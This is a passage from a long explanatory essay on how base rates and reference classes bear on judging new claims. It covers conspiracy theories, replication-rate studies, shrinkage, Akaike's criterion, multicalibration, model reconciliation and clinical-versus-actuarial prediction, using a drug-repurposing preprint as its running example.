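The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By Bayes' rule this is true of any claim with very low starting odds, but we can't tell from the saying which claims those are.

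*Extraordinary claims*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, calls a claim extraordinary if it contains complexity or precise detail that nothing yet supports, or if it violates deep generalisations about how causes work. "This drug halves the risk in women over fifty by blocking one enzyme" is less probable than "this drug lowers the risk", because more things have to be true. The entry excludes some features that people often count against a claim, including how important its consequences would be and whether someone might have bad reasons for believing it.

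Arbital's main example is global warming, judged before looking at any temperature records. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so adding enough of it to the air should warm the planet. The consequences are enormous and the remedies expensive, but neither fact affects whether the gas absorbs infrared light. The warming would conflict with another generalisation, that summers in some country have never been hotter than 30°C. Arbital gives priority to the behaviour of the gas because scientists have measured it far more precisely and it comes earlier in the chain of causes.

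This seems right about consequences as such. Whether a drug works doesn't depend on how many people have the disease, so a claim that it works isn't less probable because the disease is common. But "large" can also describe the size of the effect, which does matter, as it did for the preprint's claim that the drug halves the risk. A system that treats "big if true" as a warning sign should check whether it is reacting to the claim's consequences or to the size of the effect.

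Important claims also attract people with something to gain. In Arbital's example, a stranger offers to rent out a New York apartment for $2,000 a month. Many people own apartments in New York, so the claim is not extraordinary, but the stranger's word is weak evidence because the offer may be a scam. The claim needs better evidence, but ordinary evidence such as the deeds is enough. High stakes can also justify asking for more evidence, even for a plausible claim, because a mistake would be expensive. For example, someone might check the title to a house before paying millions for it.

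Arbital's preference for deep generalisations is harder to apply to medicine. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light in a precise and stable way, but a drug's effect on an enzyme in a dish is a much poorer guide to its effect in patients. The shallower generalisation that most promising drugs disappoint may well predict better than the mechanism does.

### Conspiracy theories

People dismiss conspiracy theories as a class more readily than any other kind of claim. The philosophers Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor named the two main positions on this in 2010. Generalists hold that we can judge whether belief in conspiracy theories is rational without examining particular theories, and usually conclude that it isn't rational. Particularists hold that we have to look at the evidence for each theory. M R. X. Dentith, a leading particularist, counts any explanation of an event as a conspiracy theory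 if it cites a conspiracy as a main cause.

On that definition, many conspiracy theories are true. White House staff covered up their connection to the Watergate break-in, and companies do meet in secret to fix prices. People usually use the term more narrowly, for a theory that contradicts the official account and that most informed people reject. The base rate of truth in this narrower class is surely low, but partly because the definition already includes informed people's rejection. A judge who uses that base rate shouldn't count the rejection again as evidence. People also tend to stop calling a theory a conspiracy theory once someone proves it, which would keep the base rate near zero no matter how many turned out to be true.

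Generalists reasonably reply that nobody has time to investigate every theory. Disbelieving by default saves effort and is rarely wrong, and people who do so can still consider strong evidence. In this form, generalism is a view about the starting odds that a theory is true, and particularists need not object to having starting odds. Dentith argues that these odds should come from the historical record of conspiracies, which are more common than the dismissive use of "conspiracy theory" suggests.

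The two sides can agree on more if they divide conspiracy theories by something that affects whether the conspiracy could succeed, such as how many people must keep quiet and for how long. Suppose that each person in a plot has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exposing it. Twenty people who have to keep quiet for five years will succeed about 99% of the time. If 20,000 people have to keep quiet for fifty years, the chance that nobody talks is practically zero. The leak rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that people leak independently and that the public would notice a leak. But it gives a reason to doubt that thousands of engineers faked the Moon landings, and that reason doesn't apply to a cover-up by a few officials. This still judges a theory by its class, but choosing the class requires the kind of detail that particularists examine.

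### Choosing a class to win an argument

Forecasters often call class-based judgement "the outside view" and case-specific judgement "the inside view". The terms come from work on projects such as new buildings, where planners make better estimates by asking how long similar projects took. Since the late 2000s, people arguing online about science and technology have applied the outside view to much less standard cases and found that it can support almost any conclusion.

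Climate science is again an example. One person says that mainstream scientists are usually right when contrarians dispute their claims, so we should believe climate scientists without studying the details. Another groups climate science with other politicised fields, where the mainstream has a worse record. A third groups it with past predictions of catastrophe, such as the mass famines that Paul Ehrlich forecast in the 1960s, and concludes that it is almost certainly wrong. All three can cite real cases, but each knew which conclusion their class would support before they chose it.

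The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a dispute of this kind about AI in 2008. Hanson compared the arrival of advanced AI with earlier jumps in the rate of economic growth, when farming replaced foraging and industry replaced farming. Yudkowsky answered that a machine able to improve its own design would involve causes absent from those transitions, and that it was better to reason about the causes directly. That is good advice when the causes are as well understood as the physics of carbon dioxide. When they aren't, people can adjust a causal story to fit the conclusion they want at least as easily as they can choose a reference class to fit it, and the story has no track record to check it against.

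Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later complained that "outside view" had come to cover many methods, including extending trends, deferring to experts and drawing loose analogies. The research on projects supports comparison with a well-defined class of past cases, but not everything else the phrase now covers. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the phrase and say which method they were using.

There are some partial remedies. People can agree on a class before anyone looks up its base rate, which is easy for building projects but hard when everyone already knows roughly what the rates are. They can use several classes, if they allow for the overlap between them. They can also choose a class empirically by listing past disputes, recording features such as "politicised" or "predicts catastrophe", and checking which features predicted who was right. An AI system could at least avoid choosing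 a class separately for each argument. If it calls one side's claim "a typical alarmist prediction", it should be willing to apply the same class and rate to similar claims by the other side.

### Claims selected to persuade

One argument for suspicion still holds. Some claims reach us because someone reworked them until they were convincing, or because only the convincing versions spread. Arguments for such claims are poor evidence, even if we can't find a flaw in them.

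An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims are true. An honest attempt to argue for a claim sounds convincing 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A reader who hears one attempt for each claim will find 90 true claims and 90 false ones convincing, so a convincing claim has a 50% chance of being true. Now suppose that each claim's supporters make ten attempts and publish only the best. Nearly all the true claims will have a convincing argument, but so will about 586 (65%) of the false ones. A convincing claim is now true only 15% of the time, even though the share of true claims hasn't changed and no individual argument has become worse.

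The same thing happens in research when someone runs ten analyses and reports the one that worked. It also explains Price's hesitation about ticket number 1, because a storyteller would pick that number.

Selection is a matter of degree, because nearly every claim that reaches a stranger has survived some competition for attention. The suspicion also falls on honest people, since someone who has found a real danger will sound much like someone who has invented one. A reader who discounts all alarming arguments will ignore both. The honest person's best response is to offer evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. For the preprint, this could be an analysis plan that the author published before seeing the data, or a dataset that anyone can check. A better-written introduction would not help, because a judge who reasons this way discounts eloquence but still gives a sound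 experiment its full weight.

### Judging scientific theories wholesale

A system might also doubt the preprint because science in general has often been wrong. Philosophers of science call a version of this argument the pessimistic induction. Larry Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory we still accept, one could find six we now reject, so our present theories will probably fail as well. According to the opposing "no-miracles argument", successful theories must be at least roughly true, because otherwise their success would be a miracle.

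Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, argue that both sides of the debate over scientific realism neglect base rates. A theory's success is like a positive result on a medical test. Even if false theories seldom succeed, most successful theories could be false if true ones are rare enough among the candidates.

Nobody knows how rare true theories are. To find out, we would need to list the candidate theories and know which are true, and Magnus and Callender doubt that there is even a neutral way to count them. It is unclear, for example, how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there were. Magnus and Callender argue that defenders of the no-miracles argument either have independent grounds for the base rate of true theories, in which case they don't need the argument, or have to assume that a good share of our theories are true, which is what the argument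 was meant to show.

Two published replies bear on reference classes. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the charge assumes someone picked the theories at random from a population, which isn't how scientists arrive at them. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) says that realists only ever meant to defend a restricted group of "well-established" theories. Both replies give good reasons not to start from the rate among all proposed theories, but neither provides a rate for the narrower group. Magnus and Callender also point out a danger in narrowing the group by success. If scientists kept only the theories that succeeded, then every theory in the group is successful whether or not it is true, so success can't be used to distinguish the true theories from the false ones.

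Magnus and Callender recommend "retail" arguments, which concern particular things such as atoms. These arguments can also involve base rates, but researchers can usually find those rates independently. For example, physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other processes would imitate it, and they got the figure from well-tested theories of those processes. Retail and wholesale arguments differ by degree, because base rates can be more or less knowable. Nobody can check the wholesale claim that scientific theories are usually false, but researchers have checked the much narrower claim that significant results in psychology journals usually fail when someone repeats the study.

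### Measured rates of replication

Replicating a finding means testing the same claim again with new data. In the best-known project, the Open Science Collaboration repeated studies from three psychology journals. It obtained a significant result for 36 of the 97 findings that had originally been significant, according to Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021). In two later projects, Colin Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated 11 of 18 economics experiments and 13 of 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*, as *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes.

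The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) randomly selected papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, but could attempt only the replications that were feasible. They tested 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one.

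| Findings tested again | Number | Significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, three journals | 97 | 37% |
| Economics experiments | 18 | 61% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% |
| Online experiments in *PNAS* | 26 | 54% |
| SCORE, six disciplines | 164 papers | 49% |

For published social science, then, it is reasonable to start with a credence of about 50% that a finding will replicate. This isn't quite the probability that the finding is true because, as Tyner and colleagues note, a replication can miss a real effect by chance, and both studies can share a flaw that produces the same wrong answer.

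The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data, so it partly counts the original result again. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect size fell within the replication's margin of error. The median effect, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A claim that an effect exists therefore has a higher base rate than a claim that it is a given size, which is the kind the preprint makes.

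Academic field made less difference to replication than experts had expected. Forecasters in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* thought that findings in economics would replicate most often and those in psychology and education least often. Their survey and betting-market forecasts agreed closely (correlation 0.935). But of the six disciplines, economics had the lowest replication rate (42.5%) and education the highest (63.1%), with psychology at 49.0%. With only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers, Tyner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between fields. The data therefore don't support the forecasters' ranking, though they don't show that it is backwards either. A judge has little evidence for rating a social science claim more or less plausible because of its discipline.

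Narrower classes within a field may differ more. In the Open Science Collaboration's project, only 25% of the social psychology findings replicated. Replication Index points out that someone who bet against every finding in social psychology would be right 75% of the time, but would also dismiss the quarter that replicated.

Nobody has a reliable rate to put in the formula for preregistered studies, whose authors publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Preregistration should help, because it prevents people from choosing the best of ten analyses afterwards. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, say that some recent studies suggest it does make findings more credible but that the evidence is still limited. One widely reported paper found that 86% of replications succeeded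 when laboratories used preregistration and other rigorous methods. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted it in 2024, partly because the authors had not preregistered the analysis behind that result.

Sharing data and code has a clearer effect on whether others get the same numbers from the same data. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE teams approximately reproduced 91% of papers that shared both, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. But the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes this check isn't much more likely to pass the others.

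### How often the hypotheses were true to begin with

These rates all describe claims already backed by a significant result. The pre-study odds in Ioannidis's formula are harder to measure, because researchers rarely publish the hypotheses that failed. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) estimated them indirectly in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*. Before replications of 44 psychology studies, they gave researchers $100 each to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated. A contract's final price is roughly the probability of replication that traders assigned to the study.

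From that price one can work backwards. A study replicates either because the hypothesis is true and the replication detects it, or because the hypothesis is false and the replication gives a false alarm. If the replication has a 95% chance of detecting a true effect and a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the right direction (round figures for illustration), then

price = 0.95p + 0.025(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the hypothesis is true after the original study. The average price was 55 cents, which gives a p of 57%. Dividing these odds by the likelihood ratio of the original result then gives the probability before anyone ran the study.

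Dreber and colleagues did this for each study with its own figures. The median probability was 8.8% before the original study and 56% after it. A successful replication raised the median to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6.3%. The first increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 13, close to the 16 used for the preprint earlier. The starting probability of 8.8% is close to odds of 1:10. But the individual priors ranged from 0.7% to 66%, so the median is a poor guide to any one hypothesis.

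The 8.8% estimate is based on traders' beliefs, which were too optimistic. Their average price was 55 cents, but only 16 of the 41 completed replications (39%) succeeded. Using 39% instead gives a prior of about 5%. The 8.8% could also be too low. If some of the original researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one, their significant results were weaker evidence than the formula assumes, so the hypotheses must have been more probable beforehand to reach the same 57%. It would be safer to say "around one in ten" than "8.8%".

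The markets also show how much a judge can gain by looking at individual studies. Counting a price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the markets were correct for 29 of the 41 studies, or 71%. Someone who knew the base rate and predicted failure every time would have been correct for 61%. In the project by Holzmeister and colleagues, traders bet on 41 online experiments, and the researchers then replicated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but only four of the bottom 12. Because the experiments were selected this way, the overall replication rate of 54% may not hold for all 41.

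*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four such projects, with 103 findings, and concluded that researchers have information about which findings will replicate. In SCORE, where about half of the papers replicated, two methods of collecting human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time on their best measures, according to the Center for Open Science. Three automated systems built for the programme did not predict consistently well.

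People seem to make worse predictions when there is no earlier result to examine. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports on 22 hypotheses that researchers were about to test with new experimental designs. Neither a market with 39 active traders nor a survey predicted the results well. This is one small set of hypotheses, but it suggests that the content of a claim helps most when it includes a study that one can criticise. The preprint includes one, so a system can assess the study as well as the class. The starting rate is the weaker part of the calculation, because none of these projects measured how often claims about repurposed drugs hold up. The nearest medical figure that Dreber and colleagues cite comes from preclinical cancer research, where an industrial laboratory could reproduce only 6 of 53 landmark findings.

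## Statistical methods for weighing a class against the case

Suppose someone did measure how often claims about repurposed drugs hold up, and the rate was 5%. Suppose also that researchers had already tested four claims very like the preprint's, about related drugs and the same disease, and two held up. A judge would start at 50% using the four close precedents, or at 5% using the wider class. Under Reichenbach's rule, the judge picks one figure or the other, depending on whether four cases count as "reliable", but statisticians usually blend the two.

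### Shrinkage

Shrinkage means pulling an estimate from a few close cases towards the rate of a larger class. A simple version is

estimate = (s + k·m) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of close cases, s is the number of them that proved true, m is the rate in the wider class, and k sets how much weight the wider class gets. In effect, k is a number of imaginary cases that prove true at rate m. Suppose two of four close cases proved true, k is 20, and m is 5%. The imaginary cases add one true claim, so the estimate is (2 + 1)/(4 + 20), or 12.5%.

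The formula is a weighted average in which the close cases get a weight of n/(n + k), here one sixth. With no close cases, the estimate is the wider class's 5%. With 20, the two classes count equally, and with 2,000, the wider class hardly matters. Because the narrow class's influence grows with each case, nobody has to decide at what point it becomes reliable.

The right value of k depends on how much the subclasses of the wider class differ. If nearly every kind of repurposing claim has a true rate close to 5%, two successes in four were probably luck, and k should be large. If some kinds succeed 1% of the time and others 30%, the precedents are much more informative. Let v be the variance of the true rates across subclasses. Then

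k = m(1 − m)/v − 1

Luck makes the observed rates vary more than the true ones, so a statistician has to subtract the variation it adds. Suppose a file contains many subclasses of 50 claims each, and their observed rates have a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Subtracting the square of 3.1 from the square of 5.7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 4.8 points for the true rates, which makes k about 20.

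| Standard deviation of true rates around 5% | k | Estimate after two successes in four |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 118 | 6.5% |
| 4.8 points | 20 | 12.5% |
| 10 points | 4 | 28% |

Even a few precedents can make the choice of wider class matter less. The preprint's two classes had pre-study odds of 1:10 and 1:100, and one significant result raised the probabilities to 62% and 14%. If the judge first adds the four precedents, keeping k at 20, the starting probabilities become 16% and 9%, and the same result raises them to 75% and 62%.

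This works only if the four precedents are a fair sample of similar claims. A judge who recalls them from memory will tend to think of successes such as sildenafil, which began as a heart drug. Shrinkage corrects for the small number of cases but not for the bias toward successes.

### Adding the evidence for the claim

The judge converts the starting rate to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the evidence for the claim. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 claims in a class are true, a base rate of 2%, and a second, independent dataset shows the same effect for 60% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. For a claim that passes this check, the likelihood ratio is 30, so the starting odds of 2:98 become 60:98, a probability of about 38%. Counting gives the same answer, since 12 true claims and about 20 false ones pass.

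A judge can therefore take a claim seriously even if its class has a low base rate, but the result depends heavily on how often false claims pass. If 4% of them passed instead of 2%, the ratio would be 15 and the probability 23%. People rarely know this rate well, because estimating it requires a record of the false claims that looked good as well as the true ones.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares the likelihood a language model assigns to the same claim under a factual and a non-factual condition, then converts the comparison into a probability that the claim is true. On factual statements in several languages, this substantially improved calibration and separated true from false about as well as the best competing method. The method relies on the model's existing factual knowledge, which doesn't cover whether a new claim is true. For the preprint, the comparison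 might therefore mostly reflect how true and false medical claims tend to be worded.

### Counting a feature twice

Using a feature both to choose the class and as evidence can badly distort the answer. A judge who starts from the 38% rate for claims confirmed in a second dataset, then multiplies the odds by 30 because the preprint has such a confirmation, gets 95%.

This mistake is easier to make when two features usually go together. For example, large research teams might make true claims more often than small ones mainly because they have access to second datasets. Team size might then predict nothing within the class of confirmed claims. The safe rule is to measure each ratio among the members of the class that supplied the starting rate, after allowing for the evidence already used. The same mistake can occur with close precedents. If the four earlier claims counted as close partly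 because they too had laboratory support, the 12.5% already includes some of the value of that support.

If a user asks an AI system for the base rate of "claims like this one" after the system has read the whole paper, nobody can tell which features the number already reflects. Naming the class before asking for its rate makes it easier to find features that would be counted twice.

### Choosing a class as one chooses a model

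A judge still has to decide which wider class to start from. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposed a way to settle this in court. In one example, a woman develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her background risk look small, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant replies that she smokes. A jury would reject a class defined by handbags and a taste for sushi, but lawyers know that and offer only plausible classes, so the jury can't choose between them by intuition.

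Cheng's answer is that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A curve with too many bends follows the random noise in the data and predicts new cases badly. A class defined by too many features does the same, while a class that is too broad misses real differences. Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity, and one of the best known is Akaike's information criterion:

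AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

K is the number of rates estimated from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the outcomes that occurred. A lower score is better, and each extra rate adds 2 points.

For example, in the invented file of 400 past claims, dividing the claims by source gave the preprint a 30% chance, and dividing them by topic gave it 10%.

| How the file is divided | Rates | −2 ln L | Penalty | AIC |
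|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 25% | 449.9 | 2 | 451.9 |
| By source | 30%, 20% | 444.5 | 4 | 448.5 |
| By topic | 10%, 40% | 399.2 | 4 | 403.2 |
| By topic, with repurposing claims also divided by whether the title has a colon | 11%, 9%, 40% | 399.0 | 6 | 405.0 |

Grouping claims by topic works much better than grouping them by source, so a judge who must choose between the two figures should use the topic figure, 10%. Splitting the repurposing claims by title improves the fit a little, as almost any split would, but by less than the penalty for splitting them.

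Cheng concedes that nobody knows how to find the single best model, so the criterion can only compare classes that somebody has proposed. That is enough for a court, where each side proposes one. An AI system could propose thousands, and the penalty is too weak for that many. By chance, about one in six meaningless features will improve the fit enough to outweigh a penalty of 2, so a system that tried a hundred would find about 16 that seemed to matter.

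In a reply to Cheng, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), the mathematician James Franklin accepts that the approach is workable but thinks other methods are just as credible. One is cross-validation, which tests a model on recorded cases that were left out when fitting it. Franklin prefers to search the data for features that correlate with the outcome, drop the redundant ones, and use the class of cases that share all the rest. In a case that both writers discuss, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. It used the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but there was good reason to think this irrelevant to the amount he carried.

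Sometimes the class that shares every relevant feature has too few members to give a rate. The judge must then return to wider classes, and Franklin says the problem of what to do when those conflict is unsolved. The preprint is in this position if its author both trawled medical records and obtained laboratory support. Akaike's criterion can show which division fits the whole file better, but it can't supply outcomes for a combination that nobody has recorded.

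### Many predictions instead of one

Someone judging thousands of claims can use data in a way that isn't possible when judging only one. Roth and Tolbert separate the individual reference class problem, which concerns one prediction, from the reference class problem at scale, which concerns a model, meaning a rule that gives a probability to every case. They accept that data can't solve the individual problem. They argue that the problem at scale would arise if two models fit the data equally well but disagreed about a large share of cases, and that enough data can rule this out.

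A model is consistent with a class if its average prediction for the class matches the share of the class that proved true, within some tolerance. The topic-based method was inconsistent with the class of claims by unknown authors, because it predicted 50 true claims and there were 60. A multicalibrated model is consistent with every class in a large collection, even where the classes overlap. The collection can include classes defined by the model's own predictions, such as "claims by unknown authors to which the model gave a 20% probability". Including these makes the model calibrated within each class as well as accurate on average.

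Calibrating a model's confidence scores within each class keeps errors in different classes from canceling out. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) aims for scores that are right on average within each group of prompts and answers, such as those about medicine. Many medical questions have settled answers, so untested claims would need their own class.

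A judge who can require estimates to be consistent with many classes at once doesn't have to choose between topic and source. Roth and Tolbert explain that the number of outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, though rare classes require more. Even so, this requirement doesn't produce a unique answer. Methods A and B both matched the rates for both topics and both kinds of author, but A gave the preprint 0% and B gave it 20%.

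### Repairing two models that disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, define a new class from the cases on which two models disagree. If the models differ by a wide margin on many cases, at least one must be noticeably wrong about the average over those cases. For instance, if one predicts 10% and the other 30%, the recorded rate must be at least 10 points away from one of them.

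To apply the procedure to methods A and B with a tolerance of 10 points, we need outcomes that were not used to build either method. Suppose we have 400 newly tested claims, 100 in each group.

1. Find the claims to which B gives a clearly higher probability than A. These are repurposing claims by unknown authors and other claims by known authors, 200 in all. They form the new reference class.
2. Compare the averages with the outcomes. A predicts 10% for this class and B predicts 30%. In fact 50 of the 200 claims proved true, or 25%, so A is 15 points too low and B is 5 points too high.
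3. Correct the worse method by adding 15 points to every prediction A makes in the class.
4. Look for remaining disagreements. For the other 200 claims A is higher, with an average of 40% against B's 20%. Again 25% proved true, so subtract 15 points from A's predictions there.
5. Stop, because A and B now differ by only 5 points in every group.

| Group of 100 claims | Proved true | B | A at the start | A after one correction | A after two |
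|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repurposing, unknown author | 15% | 20% | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Repurposing, known author | 5% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Other topic, unknown author | 45% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 45% |
| Other topic, known author | 35% | 40% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Brier score | | 0.165 | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.163 |

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the class's share of all claims times the square of the correction, here 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011. Since the score can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models agree about nearly every case. With four groups, a judge could have counted the true claims in each instead. The procedure is useful when the features define millions of combinations, because the number of outcomes it needs doesn't depend on the number of features.

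In this example, A reached the true rates only because there were so few groups and it already had the totals right. B is still 5 points off everywhere. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees agreement and not truth, since the corrections stop once the models agree, even if both are still wrong.

The example also shows why the individual problem remains. A's probability for the preprint rose from 0% to 15%, but half of the claims behind that correction were about other topics and came from known authors. If the file had contained no repurposing claims by unknown authors, those other claims alone would have produced the same correction. That may be an acceptable way to improve a model overall, but it gives the user with one preprint little reason to trust the 15%.

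Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the reconciliation procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, loan repayment and reoffending. Each run took between one and seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands. In nearly every run, the two models ended up within 20 points of each other on every case in the test data. But with more than two models, the result depended on the order in which the researchers reconciled them. On one income dataset, two orders led to final squared errors of 0.155 and 0.146. Averaging the models' predictions sometimes scored better than reconciling them.

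A more serious limit is that the procedure can't find an error that all the models share, because their predictions then don't differ. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) makes this point and adds a remedy. It compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of the most similar recorded cases, and shifts a prediction if most of the errors in those cases lie in the same direction. Language models need a check of this kind more than most models do, since they so often give the same wrong answer. If two of them reject repurposing claims too readily, getting them to agree won't correct that error.

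Haghighat and colleagues also clean the data by finding outliers, cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, and changing those outcomes to fit the models better. This can improve predictions when most outliers are recording errors. It would be a bad idea for novel claims, because a claim that every model rated implausible but that later proved true is also an outlier. Changing its recorded outcome to false would train the models as if such ratings were always right.

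### How much of this works for new claims

Insurers and hospitals can use these methods because they have many similar cases and learn the outcomes fairly soon. Roth and Tolbert estimate, ignoring constant factors, that about 34,000 outcomes would bring two fairly accurate models within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. By the same rough scaling, the 274 claims tested by the SCORE programme would bring two models within about 20 points of each other on about 80% of claims. The quick results of Behzad and colleagues suggest that fewer outcomes may be enough in practice, but narrow classes, such as repurposing claims from trawled records, would have only a few.

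The recorded outcomes are also a biased sample. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new claims are true, and that researchers follow up the 100 most promising, of which 30 are true. The recorded base rate would be 30%, compared with 5% among all the claims and about 2% among those that nobody followed up. Roth and colleagues assume that the sample represents the population of interest. If it doesn't, shrinkage, Akaike's criterion and the repair procedure will all give wrong results, and none of them will reveal the error, because each checks its results against the same record.

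Delay also biases the record. If false claims usually fail within two years and true ones take five years to confirm, almost all the three-year-old claims with a known outcome will be failures. Waiting longer fixes this, but the rate may have changed in the meantime, for example because journals began to require preregistration.

Better records of past outcomes would help. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes an algorithm that labelled what happened to people after their release, a task previously done by hand. The much larger set of outcomes improved predictions and reduced differences in error rates. A system could similarly search new papers for replications of old claims. It would find nothing about claims that nobody tested, though, and the obvious substitutes for replications are poor. Citation counts measure attention rather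 than accuracy, and a fact-checker's verdict on a new claim may itself rest on the base rate the system is trying to estimate.

When outcomes are scarce, comparing models can still show where another outcome would be most useful. Roth and colleagues suggest giving extra time and expert attention to the few cases on which models still disagree after repair. The recidivism study adds that it matters where the disagreement lies relative to the decision threshold. Two classes that give a claim probabilities of 2% and 5% will usually lead to the same advice, but the preprint's 14% and 62% fall on either side of a 50% threshold, so another outcome would be more useful there.

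## Studies comparing formulas with expert judgement

When there are few recorded outcomes, the obvious alternative is to ask an expert, who can read the whole preprint and weigh everything in it. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1920s, mostly on questions about patients, students and prisoners. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In the clinical method, someone thinks the case over and reaches a conclusion informally, while the actuarial method applies a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes.

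Meehl asked whether formulas or experts make better predictions from the same information. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) point out that this question is separate from what kind of information is used. A formula can use a nurse's note that a patient was "withdrawn", and a psychologist can make a prediction from a page of test scores without calculating anything. For a fair test, both methods must be applied to the same cases, the cases must be new to the formula, and the formula must use no information that the expert lacks. The experts also can't skip hard cases if the formula is applied to all of them.

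### What the comparisons found

In the earliest known comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend on parole by counting how many of 21 factors, such as having held a job, were in each man's favour. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were about as good as Burgess's method at identifying the men who would succeed but worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

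Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl described two later studies in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). In one, Lewis Goldberg gave 29 judges 861 new profiles from a personality questionnaire and asked whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. On average the judges were right 62% of the time, and the best judge reached 67%. A rule that added three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time. In the other, Leli and Filskov tested a rule for detecting progressive brain dysfunction. It was right in 83% of new cases, compared with 58% to 63% for clinicians who had the same test results.

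Grove and Meehl gathered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted one method as better only if its advantage was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. The experts' training and experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which gives the full analysis, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the analysis. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) reached similar results with 48 comparisons. Recht reports that 52% of these favoured the formula, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the experts.

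Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies that favoured experts, and attributed those results to chance and to the extra information that experts often had. But the studies they reviewed were about people's health and behaviour, and predicting whether a patient will relapse is not much like predicting whether a paper's finding is true. In the SCORE programme, the nearest comparison for research claims, human forecasters predicted replications fairly well, but automated systems didn't do so consistently. A formula might still beat experts at judging papers, but this would have to be tested on papers.

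### Why a simple formula is hard to beat

A formula can work with fewer close precedents than a table of base rates. A table needs enough cases for every combination of features, whereas a formula that adds points for each of ten yes-or-no factors needs only ten weights and a starting value, and every case in the file helps to estimate them. The formula can also be applied to a combination that nobody has recorded, such as a drug claim that was found by trawling through data but has laboratory support.

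Simple formulas assume that each factor counts for the same amount whatever else is true of the case. This assumption seems to do little harm in predictions about people. Grove and Meehl found that, excluding one very large study by Goldberg, formulas that let factors affect one another gained only about two percentage points over simpler ones. The assumption might do more harm with drug claims. If researchers who trawl through data look for laboratory support only after they have a result to defend, that support should count for less in their papers than in others.

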